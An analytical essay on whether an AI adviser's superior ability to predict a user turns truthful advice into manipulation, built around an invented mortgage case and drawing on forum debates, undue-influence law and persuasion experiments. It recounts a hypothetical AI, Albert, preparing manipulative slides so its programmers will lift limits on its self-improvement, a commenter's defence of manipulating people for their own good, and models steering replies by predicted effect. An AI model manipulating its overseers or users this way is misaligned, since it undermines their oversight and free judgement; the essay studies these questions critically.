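# Whether a vast capability gap turns an adviser's ordinary advice into manipulation

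## What has to be judged

People ask for advice because they want it to influence them. Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to say when that influence becomes manipulation, or what the law calls undue influence, which means influence that prevents a decision from counting as the free judgment of the person who made it. Their usual examples involve two people, neither of whom can predict the other very far. AI advisers may not fit that pattern. Some writers argue that an adviser able to model a person far better than she can model it will manipulate her whatever it says, even if every word is true. Anyone judging a complaint that such an adviser manipulated someone needs to know whether this argument is right. An invented case raises most of the questions needed to decide that.

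### The mortgage case

A 58-year-old woman asks an AI assistant whether she should mortgage her house to fund her son's business. She has used the assistant for several years. It has a record of what she has told it about her savings, her family and her fears about retirement, and it predicts her reactions well. It answers truthfully, and she does what it recommends. Did the assistant advise her or manipulate her?

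The description leaves open which way the assistant advised, whether the company behind it earns anything from the loan, whether she spoke to anybody else, and how often she takes the assistant's word without checking. Each fact matters on some views and not on others, so a judge who assumes the answers without saying so has already partly decided the case. Knowing how the business turned out doesn't settle much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people think one person can wrongfully manipulate another even for the other's benefit, and that few philosophers think harm to the target is all that makes manipulation wrong.

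The case is hard because the assistant can state the same fact in more than one way. Suppose seven in ten businesses like the son's keep up their repayments. The assistant can tell the woman that seven in ten manage it or that three in ten do not. Surgeons face the same choice, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation with "a 90% survival rate" than one with a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or put one of them first. But the surgeon knows only how patients in general tend to respond, while the assistant can predict how this woman will respond to each version tonight, given the week she has had.

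The assistant is steering the woman if it chooses what to say, or how to say it, because of the choice it expects her to make. This does not require a conscious plan. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an AI system can come to manipulate people without its developers intending it, for instance because they trained it towards a badly specified goal or designed it to keep users engaged. So a judge cannot clear the assistant merely by finding that nobody at the company wanted the woman to mortgage her house.

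Both halves of the case are plausible. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which 18% of the US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools to get it. Morga's *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) puts the figure at 16% for Generation X, to which the woman belongs. As for the mortgage, in *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974) the Court of Appeal released an English farmer who had charged his only home to a bank to support his son's company. He had trusted an assistant manager whose good faith Lord Denning did not doubt. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge*, the House of Lords later dealt with eight such cases together. In each, a wife had charged her share of the home to secure the debts of her husband or his company.

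### Three parts of the capability gap

The capability gap between the woman and the assistant is a difference in three abilities. The first is predicting how she will respond, such as which fact will frighten her, which comparison will convince her, and when she will be tired enough to agree. The second is judging the subject, here mortgages, interest rates and the prospects of small firms. The third is planning the conversation several exchanges ahead, including what to raise, in what order, and how to answer objections she has not yet made.

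In ordinary life different people have these abilities. Her accountant is much better than she is at judging the subject, but he sees her for only an hour or two a year, among many other clients, and can't predict how she will take bad news much better than a neighbour could. He also makes up his sentences as he goes. Her son can predict her very well but may know little about lending. A practised salesman plans the conversation, but he plans for types of customer and has usually met this one only that day. Some family doctors and solicitors do come to know a client over decades, and they are the nearest human comparison, but the client has had the same decades to learn the adviser's habits, which narrows the gap between them.

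Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, gives a longer list of ways a conversational AI system may outmatch the person talking to it, and most of them fall under one of the three abilities. Three concern predicting the person. The system may hold personal data about a user who knows nothing about it in return. It may read emotion in the user's voice or face while its own manner reveals none. The platform can also learn over many conversations which approaches work on a given user, who may believe that each new persona is a stranger. Two more concern judging the subject. The system has far more information than the user, from which it can pick points that nobody could check on the spot, and it is getting better at reasoning. Training in negotiation, psychology and game theory falls under planning the conversation. Rosenberg's example is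 DeepNash, a 2022 DeepMind system that learned to bluff human opponents at the board game Stratego and to give up pieces in order to win later.

Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, is mainly warning about sales agents in augmented-reality glasses that act for a paying sponsor, and much of the list is forecast rather than measured. The assistant can't see the face or measure the pulse of the woman typing a question at her kitchen table. The list also includes authority, which depends on the listener's attitude rather than the system's abilities. Rosenberg expects many people to defer blindly to systems they believe to be cleverer than themselves. That may turn out to be true of heavy users, but it does not describe the public at present. Kemp reports that only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

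People seek advice because the adviser can judge the subject better than they can, so that gap is not itself a cause for complaint. They protect themselves against a better-informed adviser by watching for hesitation, asking awkward questions, asking what the adviser stands to gain, or going home to think. A large advantage in prediction and planning could weaken all of these protections, because the adviser would anticipate the questions and have true, reassuring answers ready.

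The same advantage also makes for better advice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes guidelines under which an AI adviser would point out options the user has missed, gently mention any bias that may be affecting the user's view, and flag unusually consequential decisions. In the mortgage case, the adviser might suggest a smaller loan or remark that a parent in her position finds it hard to say no. An adviser that could not predict her at all would not know that the remark was worth making.

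### Words for influence

Advice is a view about what someone should do, offered for that person to consider. A pharmacist gives advice when she tells a customer which of two cold remedies is safe to take with his blood-pressure tablets. The word describes what the speaker offers and doesn't specify how it affects the listener, so by this definition the same sentence could be both advice and manipulation.

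Persuasion here means influencing people by giving them reasons. Gabriel and colleagues define rational persuasion as influencing people by appealing to their rational faculties. If a man takes up running because a friend explained what it would do for his heart, the friend has persuaded him.

Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor fair persuasion. Some accounts define it as bypassing reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Everyday cases are still easy to recognise. For example, a father who wants his daughter home for the holidays tells her not to worry about him because he is used to eating alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten familiar tactics, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, and making a person doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

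Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. A landlord coerces a tenant if he tells her to sign the new lease tonight or find the locks changed in the morning.

Undue influence, unlike the other terms, describes what has happened to the decision. Suppose a widower's live-in carer cooks for him, drives him and decides who may visit, and after a year of this he leaves her everything. Even if she never lied to him or threatened him, the choice may no longer really have been his. Courts have sometimes undone such choices without finding that the stronger party did anything wrongful.

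The borders between these are not sharp. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King class this as manipulation, yet the doctor has said nothing false and the patient could have refused. Much of the doctor's influence comes from his role, since the same remark from a stranger on a train would not have had this effect. Gabriel and colleagues likewise allow that the relationship between two parties, and what people expect of such relationships, may affect whether an act is manipulative.

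In the mortgage case, the assistant did not coerce the woman, because it made no threat, and it told her no lies. Deception, meaning influence that aims at a false belief, is still possible, because a selection of true statements can mislead. But suppose she ended the conversation with an accurate picture of the risks. If the assistant still manipulated her, it did so using true statements.

### Four verdicts

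(a) *The gap alone makes all advice manipulative.* On this verdict, the judge need not read the conversation. If the assistant could foresee what each possible answer would lead the woman to do, it made her decision for her whichever answer it gave, and honesty and good intentions are no defence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes near to this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which argues that the line between counsel and manipulation is hard to draw and makes less sense the better one party can model the other. Verdict (a) differs in that it keeps the line and counts all advice given across such a gap as manipulation.

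(b) *Only particular acts are manipulative, and the gap only gives more opportunity for them.* On this view, the judgment depends on the transcript. If the assistant brought up the son's disappointment just when the woman began to waver, and did so because she was wavering, that may be manipulation, as it would be if her sister had done it. If it set out the risks and alternatives fairly, she has no grounds for complaint, however well it could predict her. A more capable adviser can manipulate more often and with less chance of being caught.

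(c) *The gap creates a presumption of undue influence, which the adviser can rebut.* The judge starts from the relationship and how much the woman put at stake, and the assistant's side must prove that she chose freely. Evidence that she took advice from someone free of the assistant's influence and interests might be enough. Without such proof, the judge treats the decision as not properly hers, even though nobody has identified a manipulative sentence.

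(d) *The wrong is domination or dependence, and neither is manipulation.* Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. Dependence is the share of her decisions in which a person follows the adviser's word without checking it herself. A judge may find the mortgage advice excellent and still think something is wrong with the woman's position, because she cannot hold the assistant to account or has stopped making up her own mind. The remedy would then have little to do with the mortgage.

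Some of these verdicts are compatible. A judge may think that only particular acts manipulate, as in (b), and also that such acts are so hard to detect that the burden of proof should shift, as in (c). Verdict (d) is compatible with either, since a person can be both manipulated and dependent. Verdict (a) is harder to combine with the others. It contradicts (b) outright, and if it is true, nothing short of closing the gap could rebut the presumption in (c). The verdicts also differ on where the wrong lies. Under (b) it lies in something the assistant did, and under (d) in the relationship between the two parties. Verdict (c) starts from the relationship but results in a ruling on one decision, while under (a) every act is wrong because of the relationship behind it.

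The argument for (a) should come first, because if it succeeds the details of the conversation hardly matter. One of its premises is a factual claim about how far AI advisers outstrip the people they advise, so the evidence on the size of the gap comes next. A judge can then consider the assistant's answer by itself and ask whether it is manipulative under any theory of manipulation. If it isn't, the judge still has to test the relationship, first against the law of undue influence and then against the duties of a fiduciary, someone entrusted with another's interests who owes that person loyalty. Dependence takes months or years to form, so a single evening's conversation shows little about it. The judge has to follow the woman and the assistant over that longer period before asking what could clear the assistant and whether the wrong, if there was one, lay in the act or in the relationship.

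## The argument that superior prediction makes all advice manipulation

The argument for verdict (a) appeared in a few lines on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Douglas Reay had posted a puzzle there, *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, about an AI system called Albert. A rival system is about to overtake Albert, and Albert wants its programmers to lift the limits on how fast it may improve itself. It prepares an accurate, neutral slide presentation, but predicts that they will follow procedure and wait for a committee. It then prepares a second presentation that it predicts will work, with phrases that echo horror films it knows they have seen and arguments that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. Reay asked which presentation a friendly AI would show.

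A commenter called VAuroch denied that Albert had an honest option, though most people would call the horror-film slides manipulative and the neutral slides honest. VAuroch argued that if someone can "reliably predict your actions based on its responses", it "cannot help but manipulate you", because any information it gives you will influence you in a way it already knows. On this view, even putting true conclusions on slides instead of in plain text is manipulation if the AI expects the slides to get a different response.

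VAuroch's comment was part of a defence of manipulation, which held that manipulating people is in their interest if they would certainly regret the decision they would make unaided. Anyone who uses the sentence as an accusation has to deal with this defence. If every answer from a good predictor is manipulation, including the kindest and most useful one, then either the predictor does wrong whatever it does or manipulation is sometimes harmless. If manipulation is sometimes harmless, a judge who finds that the assistant manipulated the woman still doesn't know whether she has a grievance.

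### The premises

Applied to the woman and her mortgage, and with the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The assistant can predict which choice each of its possible answers will lead her to make.
2. It must give some answer. Silence and vagueness count as answers, since it can predict their effects too.
3. So, whatever it answers, it selects her choice.
4. She can neither detect this nor correct for it.
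5. To select a person's choice in a way that she can neither detect nor correct for is to manipulate her.
6. Therefore the assistant manipulates her, whatever it answers.

VAuroch infers manipulation directly from known influence, without a premise about detection. Adding one makes the argument more plausible, because people can often correct for an influence they know about. A customer who notices that a car dealer quotes only monthly payments can multiply by 48 to get the total for a four-year loan. Premise 5 usually goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

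Premise 2 is hard to dispute. The assistant could decline to discuss the mortgage, but a woman who has consulted it for years will read something into that. Premise 1 is a factual claim that can be more or less true, and finding out how much present systems can influence people requires measurement. Even if it were completely true, premise 3 would not quite follow, because people are often easiest to predict when they are least open to influence. Suppose the woman has already made up her mind and will sign no matter what anyone tells her. The assistant can then predict her decision perfectly, but it does not select the outcome, because every answer it could give leads to the same one.

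A worse problem is that "selects" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the assistant knows which choice will follow from its answer, or it could mean that the assistant gives the answer because that choice will follow, which is steering. If it means knowing, premise 3 follows well enough from the first two premises, but premise 5 is doubtful. Premise 5 is much more plausible if the word means steering, but then premise 3 no longer follows, since an adviser can know the effect of an answer and give it for some other reason. The argument looks sound to a reader who takes "selects" to mean knowing in premise 3 and steering in premise 5.

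### Byrnes's version

In May 2026, Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, took a different approach in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which starts with how people ordinarily think about choices. Someone watching a friend with a cup of coffee can't predict each movement of the friend's hand, but can predict that the friend will drink the coffee, and explains this by saying that the friend wants it. Byrnes claims that in this everyday view the wanting has no cause, so the explanation stops with the person. When people discover an earlier cause, they feel that the choice was less their own. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry, and Byrnes suggests that someone who thinks about this may feel slightly "puppeteered" by it. The more confidently someone can predict the choice from the hidden cause, the stronger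 this feeling is.

On this account, people decide whether someone was manipulated by tracing the causes of that person's action back until they reach someone's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the action back to Bob. If nobody lied, they stop at Ahmed.

But Ahmed's choices have causes too, including his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. An adviser that models him well can see those causes, which is why Byrnes thinks better modelling makes talk of manipulation and agency less coherent. Somebody balancing a pile of rocks has no notion of letting the rocks fulfil themselves, and Byrnes suspects that a sufficiently capable AI would see people in much the same way. The words "counsel" and "manipulation" would still carry approval and disapproval. People who get good at influencing others tend to describe what they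 do in approving terms, which is why a book on the subject is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and not *How to Win Friends and Manipulate People*.

Byrnes is worried about a design problem, that a system instructed not to manipulate people might come to regard whatever it did as helpful counsel. Verdict (a), that all the assistant's advice is manipulation, may be the opposite mistake, and Byrnes's reasoning does not support it. If there is no real distinction between manipulation and counsel, a judge has no more reason to call all the advice manipulation than to call it all counsel. The reasoning does offer an answer to the obvious defence that the assistant only advised and the woman decided. Byrnes thinks this defence seems conclusive only to people who can't see why she decided as she did.

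The underlying psychological claim has mixed support. According to *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, the experience of free will often goes with a belief that one could rewind time and choose differently with everything else the same, which is close to Byrnes's picture. But Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, gave people stories in which neuroscientists can predict every decision from earlier brain activity. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, imagine the equipment as a lightweight cap that lets scientists know what the wearer will decide before the wearer does. Most participants in the 2014 experiments saw no threat to free will in such predictions unless the story also raised concerns about someone manipulating the person.

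These readers still saw agency under perfect prediction, which suggests that the ordinary idea of agency doesn't require choices without causes. They also distinguished between knowing what someone will do and getting her to do it, a distinction that verdict (a) denies. An adviser is in a more awkward position than a scientist reading a scan, though, because it speaks to the person after predicting what she will do.

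Commenters on Byrnes's post also questioned whether the concept of manipulation depends on an uncaused will. One described a deceiver as someone who tells another person falsehoods or partial truths, predictably gives her false beliefs, and profits when she acts on them. Better models of people do not make this description less coherent. Byrnes answered that the example relies on the deceiver aiming to influence what the victim ends up wanting, and on an observer who takes the victim's side. That seems right, but a court can look into both. A judge can also use a less exact definition than the one Byrnes is looking for, which must be exact enough to build into a machine's motives.

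### A worked example

Suppose the assistant can present the same true facts to the woman in two orders. One starts with her son's order book and then explains what happens to the house if he fails. The other starts with the house. She has a 70% chance of taking out the mortgage if she reads about the order book first, and a 30% chance if she reads about the house first. Another parent might react the other way round, so the assistant has to work out which order makes her more likely to take out the mortgage. Let q be the probability that it gets this right.

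An assistant that wants her to take the mortgage will give the version it believes to be stronger. It gives the version that really is stronger with probability q, and the weaker one with probability 1 − q, so the chance that she takes the mortgage is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

An assistant that can only guess has q = 0.5, and the chance is 50%. The chance rises to 54% at q = 0.6 and 70% at q = 1. An assistant that wants to stop her will give the version it believes to be weaker, and by the same reasoning the chance is then 0.7 − 0.4q. Two other assistants don't use their predictions of her choice. One always starts with the risk to the house, and the other tosses a coin.

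| Chance that she takes the mortgage | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant wants the mortgage | 50% | 54% | 70% |
| Assistant wants to prevent it | 50% | 46% | 30% |
| Assistant always starts with the house | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Assistant tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Skill at predicting her choice makes no difference in the bottom two rows, because it changes what she does only when the assistant picks the wording by its effect on her choice. The top two rows show how much her decision then depends on the assistant's goal. They differ by 0.4(2q − 1), which is zero at q = 0.5, eight percentage points at q = 0.6 and forty at q = 1.

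The 0.4 in the formula is how much the wording changes her probability of taking the mortgage. If the two versions had led to probabilities of 52% and 48%, even a perfect predictor could have shifted that probability by only four percentage points by choosing between them. So a judge has to consider how easily wording influences her, as well as how well the assistant can predict her.

At q = 1, the assistant trying to prevent the mortgage and the one that always starts with the house say the same thing to her, with the same result. They would differ only with a customer more easily put off by hearing about the order book first, because the assistant trying to prevent the mortgage would then start with the order book.

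### Foreseeing the effect without choosing it

A defender of verdict (a) can reply that the bottom rows of the table prove very little. Suppose the assistant that always starts with the house predicts perfectly. It knows that she will probably refuse the mortgage if it follows its rule and probably accept if it doesn't. If it follows the rule, it may not have picked the words for their effect, but it knowingly brought the effect about when it could have brought about the opposite. On VAuroch's account this is manipulation, because influencing someone in a known way is enough.

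Foresight brings responsibility. A man who reverses over a bicycle he knows is behind his car can't excuse himself by saying that he only wanted to get out of the drive. Likewise, if the assistant can see that its usual phrasing will lead this woman into a disastrous choice, it should be held responsible for using it anyway. But a person can be responsible for an effect without having manipulated anyone. A station clerk who tells a passenger that the last train has gone knows that she will take a taxi. He had to say something, and his answer determined what she did, but nobody would say he manipulated her. He would not start manipulating passengers merely by getting better at predicting what they will do.

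The defender may say that the clerk had only one true answer to give, while the assistant had two. This difference is real, and the reply is strongest here. When several answers are equally fair, the facts alone don't justify choosing one, so the adviser needs another reason. "People tend to skim whatever comes last, and the house is what you could lose" would be enough, because it holds whichever way she is going to decide, and the assistant could tell it to her. If the assistant can offer no such reason, the only difference it knows of between the two answers is what she will do after hearing them, and a judge may fairly suspect that it chose on that basis.

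One commenter on Reay's puzzle wanted to shut Albert down as soon as it began "optimization within a prediction involving programmer reactions", meaning that it chose among actions by how the programmers would react. Another asked how a system trying to get anything from its programmers, even information about their values, could avoid doing this. Asking a clear question requires predicting how the other person will take it. So the rule would forbid too much unless it distinguished choosing words to produce a particular decision from choosing words the listener will understand.

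### Prediction and control

In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), Vladimir Nesov argues that a decision remains one's own however well somebody else can predict it. Nesov compares the predictor to an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine code. The machine code may look nothing like the original program, but the original still determines what it does. Similarly, a forecast of the woman's decision is right because of how she reasons, and if she reasoned differently, the forecast would have to be different.

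Nesov then imagines a superintelligence that shows somebody a formal proof of what she is about to do. She can adopt a policy of ignoring such proofs and doing whatever she thinks best, in which case the proof does not control what she does. She gives up the decision only if she defers to proofs about herself. Suppose instead that she always does the opposite of what she is told she will do, such as refusing to sign when told she will sign. Then no forecast that the superintelligence announces to her can be true.

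This protects her less than it seems to. The assistant can still privately predict how she will react to each announcement, and it doesn't have to announce anything. A commenter pointed out to Nesov that a superintelligence trying to manipulate someone would have no reason to show its proof. If forced to show one, it would look for a proof that the person would go along with even after seeing it.

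The same commenter usefully explained what turns prediction into control. An agent must predict how the outcome depends on the inputs, work backwards from the outcome it wants to the inputs that would produce it, and be able to choose those inputs. It can then determine the outcome, within the limits of what the inputs can do. It need not control every detail, just as a person can boil water by putting a kettle on a lit stove without directing the heat through each molecule. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but has no inputs to choose, whereas an adviser chooses inputs every time it speaks. The reply that prediction is not control is therefore correct, but it establishes only that an adviser who can predict the outcome and choose the inputs need not work backwards from a decision it wants.

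Another commenter thought Nesov's claim was formally true but not very useful. If someone can unfailingly arrange the setting of all my decisions, my own reasoning is still the immediate cause of what I do, but no longer the ultimate cause. Nesov replied that a person so thoroughly overridden is no longer there to make decisions, so we need an account of which influences can reach a person without warping her. This reply concedes much of the objection. It leaves the woman's decision her own even though the assistant predicted it, but a judge cannot use it to determine whether the assistant's words were among the influences that warp.

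Compatibilists hold that a decision can have causes and still be free. Nahmias (2015), in an essay for *Scientific American*, describes lying awake trying out opening sentences while neurons fired. That neural activity explains why the options came to mind and why certain words were written, and in Nahmias's view it also explains how the writer has free will. A compatibilist can say that the mortgage is the woman's own decision if it comes from her weighing her son's future against her retirement, even though that weighing has causes, including what the assistant told her. Critics reply that if a decision can be caused and still be free, it is hard to see why being caused by a manipulator should make it unfree. A compatibilist has to say which causes make a decision unfree, and theories of manipulation can be read as attempts to do so. The assistant's foresight is not, by itself, a plausible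 candidate.

Spouses and parents have always predicted their families' choices. A man married for thirty years may know that his wife will drop the holiday if he mentions what it costs and book it if he mentions the grandchildren. If prediction made all influence manipulation, almost anything he said to her would be manipulation. The defender of verdict (a) has a good but limited reply, which is that his wife knows his habits equally well and can allow for them, so premise 4 is false of her.

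The argument fails for small children. A four-year-old doesn't know that her mother can predict her reactions, and couldn't correct for it if she did. When the mother says the stove is hot, she knows the child will pull her hand away, and she also knows what would happen if she said nothing. The first four premises all hold, at least if "selecting" means knowing the result of each option, but she hasn't manipulated anyone. Perhaps she has when she asks whether the child would like the red coat or the blue one, so that the question of whether to go out never comes up. The mother's foresight and the child's helplessness are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Premise 5 is therefore false if "selecting" means knowing, and premise 3 doesn't follow if it means steering. Either way, the capability gap alone can't establish verdict (a).

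An adult may well be entitled not to relate to her adviser as a child relates to her mother. But this is an objection to her position, and she could make it even if everything the assistant said was like the warning about the stove. It belongs with verdict (d), the view that the wrong is domination or dependence.

People would not always condemn steering, even when nobody notices it. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a superintelligence that helps someone find a spouse by having a stranger's self-driving car bump into his when both of them are in the mood to meet somebody. The commenter likened this to a friend who seats two single people together at dinner, and counted that as helping. Plenty of people would accept the dinner but object to the collision. Both matchmakers choose their method for its predicted effect, so these people's reasons would presumably concern what each method does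 to the people involved.

### An adviser with no preference about the choice

The defender can still try to repair the argument by adding the premise that capable advisers do in fact steer people. Stuart Armstrong supports this premise in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, arguing that almost any AI that is not perfectly indifferent to what people do has a reason to influence them, because their actions help or hinder its goals. This includes friendly systems, which would at least want people to be happy. In this version of the argument, the assistant's motive to steer comes from its goals, and the capability gap only makes the steering more effective.

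Byrnes considers and rejects the proposal that an adviser should give the woman the relevant information but have no preference about what she ends up wanting or doing. He finds that it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation rather well, but argues that nobody can explain something new and counterintuitive to another person without caring whether that person understands. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused, thinks of another example, and plans how to clear up the confusion. That is optimisation aimed at the listener's beliefs, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it will change what she wants as well. Byrnes has in mind AI systems explaining difficult discoveries to researchers, but the point also applies to everyday advice, since an assistant would be a poor adviser if it did not care whether the woman understood that the lender could sell her house.

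Byrnes's objection succeeds against an adviser that is indifferent to everything in the listener's mind, but it is less clear that it succeeds against one that is indifferent only to the listener's choice. A commenter suggested that an AI might try to get people to fully understand its evidence and arguments without trying to influence what they conclude. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not press them further. In the mortgage case, the assistant would keep explaining until the woman could say in her own words what would happen if her son stopped paying, and then stop, whether or not she meant to sign.

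Such an adviser would still affect what she chose. Suppose she understands the facts better when she hears about the house first. As the assistant gets better at predicting what she will understand, it will choose that version more often, and the chance of a mortgage will fall towards 30%, although the assistant never took the mortgage into account. That seems unobjectionable, because she chooses differently through understanding what she is risking. Suppose instead that the company has trained the assistant to give answers that users thank it for, and that she is most grateful for encouragement. The assistant will increasingly put the order book first, and the chance will rise towards 70%, again without any preference about the mortgage. A judge therefore needs to know what the assistant was selecting for, as well as whether it cared what she chose.

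Max Harms, another AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes, would distinguish between a person's plans and the values behind them. Harms was once driving home through a small town, learned that an accident had closed the road, and took a detour. The news changed the plan but not the wish to get home. An adviser that respected this distinction could tell the woman the interest rate, but could not try to change how much her son's approval mattered to her by telling her harrowing stories about sons who never forgave their mothers. Byrnes conceded that an earlier remark about true facts changing what people want might have been an overstatement, but still saw no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI in question. A judge could use the distinction more easily, though a parent's hopes for a child do not divide neatly into plans and values.

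Another commenter proposed checking how much the outcome depends on the listener. An AI whose goal is a world with pink ponies will tailor its arguments to bring each person round to pink ponies, even people who hate horses. If the AI is giving advice, where the conversation ends depends on who is listening. An investigator could test the assistant by asking the mortgage question twice, once as a parent who cares most about keeping her independence in old age and once as a parent who would give up anything for her son, and seeing whether both came away ready to sign. The commenter allowed that good advice will sometimes bring everybody to the same answer, as a warning not to take two medicines together should.

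### Whether explanation can be separated from manipulation

All this assumes that understanding is a safe goal, which Armstrong also doubts. An adviser with the best intentions, explaining something important to a less intelligent listener, will simplify, leaving out some arguably relevant details and stressing whatever helps the listener see its point. A clever manipulator would do the same. Truthfulness does not distinguish the two, since an adviser can tell people the whole truth and still manipulate them by the order in which it presents the facts. The only difference Armstrong can find is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding, which is hard to measure. Rewarding the adviser for improving understanding also means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which is what we were trying to prevent.

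A commenter asked whether a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that nobody can call them wrong without relying on their own values. Armstrong later said that explanation could probably be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define explanation free of manipulation. The commenter was more hopeful about defining explanation than about listing every improper way to influence someone. Similarly, in computer security it is usually safer to list what a system may accept than everything it must refuse.

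Armstrong's conclusion is milder than the argument leading up to it. He concludes that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but that explanation still differs from extreme manipulation, so the worst practices are worth banning. This is a sensible position about a vague concept, but it doesn't support verdict (a), because the lack of a sharp line doesn't make every explanation manipulative. The objection about teachers supports the same point. If aiming at a state of mind were enough for manipulation, every competent lesson would qualify, and the word would no longer distinguish the conduct people now complain about.

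Another commenter on Armstrong's post showed that advice can improve someone's understanding and still be manipulative. Imagine a gambler choosing between two slot machines. She expects the first to pay 1 per play on average and the second to pay 2, but they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she plays the second. An adviser then shows her a long run of genuine results from the second machine only. She learns, correctly, that it pays about 2/3, but she still believes the first pays 1, so she switches. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she earns about 1/6 less per play on average. The commenter would call this manipulation if the adviser did it on purpose.

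The woman could be in the gambler's position. Suppose she is choosing between taking the mortgage and selling up to move somewhere smaller. She is too optimistic about both, and selling is the better choice. An assistant could lead her to sign the mortgage by telling her a great deal about the costs of moving, all of it accurate, and nothing new about the mortgage. A judge who checked only whether each statement in the transcript was true and whether she had understood it would find nothing wrong. The judge would also have to ask what she still believed about the mortgage and why the assistant hadn't corrected it.

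## Establishing how large the gap is

The argument for verdict (a) rests on the claim that the woman can neither detect nor correct for what her assistant does to her. The argument fails even if the claim is true, but a judge still needs to know how far it is true, because the case for presuming undue influence, or for worrying about dependence, also gets stronger as advisers become harder to resist. The claim has two parts. One is that she cannot resist the assistant, so she ends up wherever it pushes her. The other is that she cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Either part can be true without the other, since a stubborn person may resist advice he can't judge, and a tired person may give in to advice he thinks is poor.

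### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers then varied one factor at a time.

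| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power used in training | 1.59 | Rose with size among models trained alike |
| Picking each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, possibly chance | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
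| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 62% accurate instead of 78%, for one GPT-4o version |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | – |

Picking replies by their predicted effect is a clear case of steering. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, but it raised the persuasiveness of commercial models by only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies were too alike. In the mortgage example, too, perfect prediction made little difference when the two wordings had similar effects.

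Personalisation added little. Models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. No version added as much as one point. This counts against the view that the danger lies in being modelled as an individual, but the evidence conflicts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 experiment in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than untailored ones. The models also had only about as much information as a canvasser could learn on a doorstep. The woman's assistant has years of her conversations, and nobody has measured how much that adds.

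The quantity of information mattered most. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences between conditions. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be the least accurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and persuaded no better. More likely, a model trying to supply more facts gets more of them wrong. If so, an adviser loses little persuasive power by being honest, and we can't infer much about how strongly the assistant influenced the woman from a finding that it told her only the truth.

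### Against human experts

A judge may want to compare the assistant with the most persuasive people the woman could have met. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told which they were talking to. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional charity canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after researching the issues for eight hours, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 persuaders in the opinion contests of the first two studies did better than the AI average.

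The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Eight hours with the tool brought no statistically clear improvement. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. But when the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

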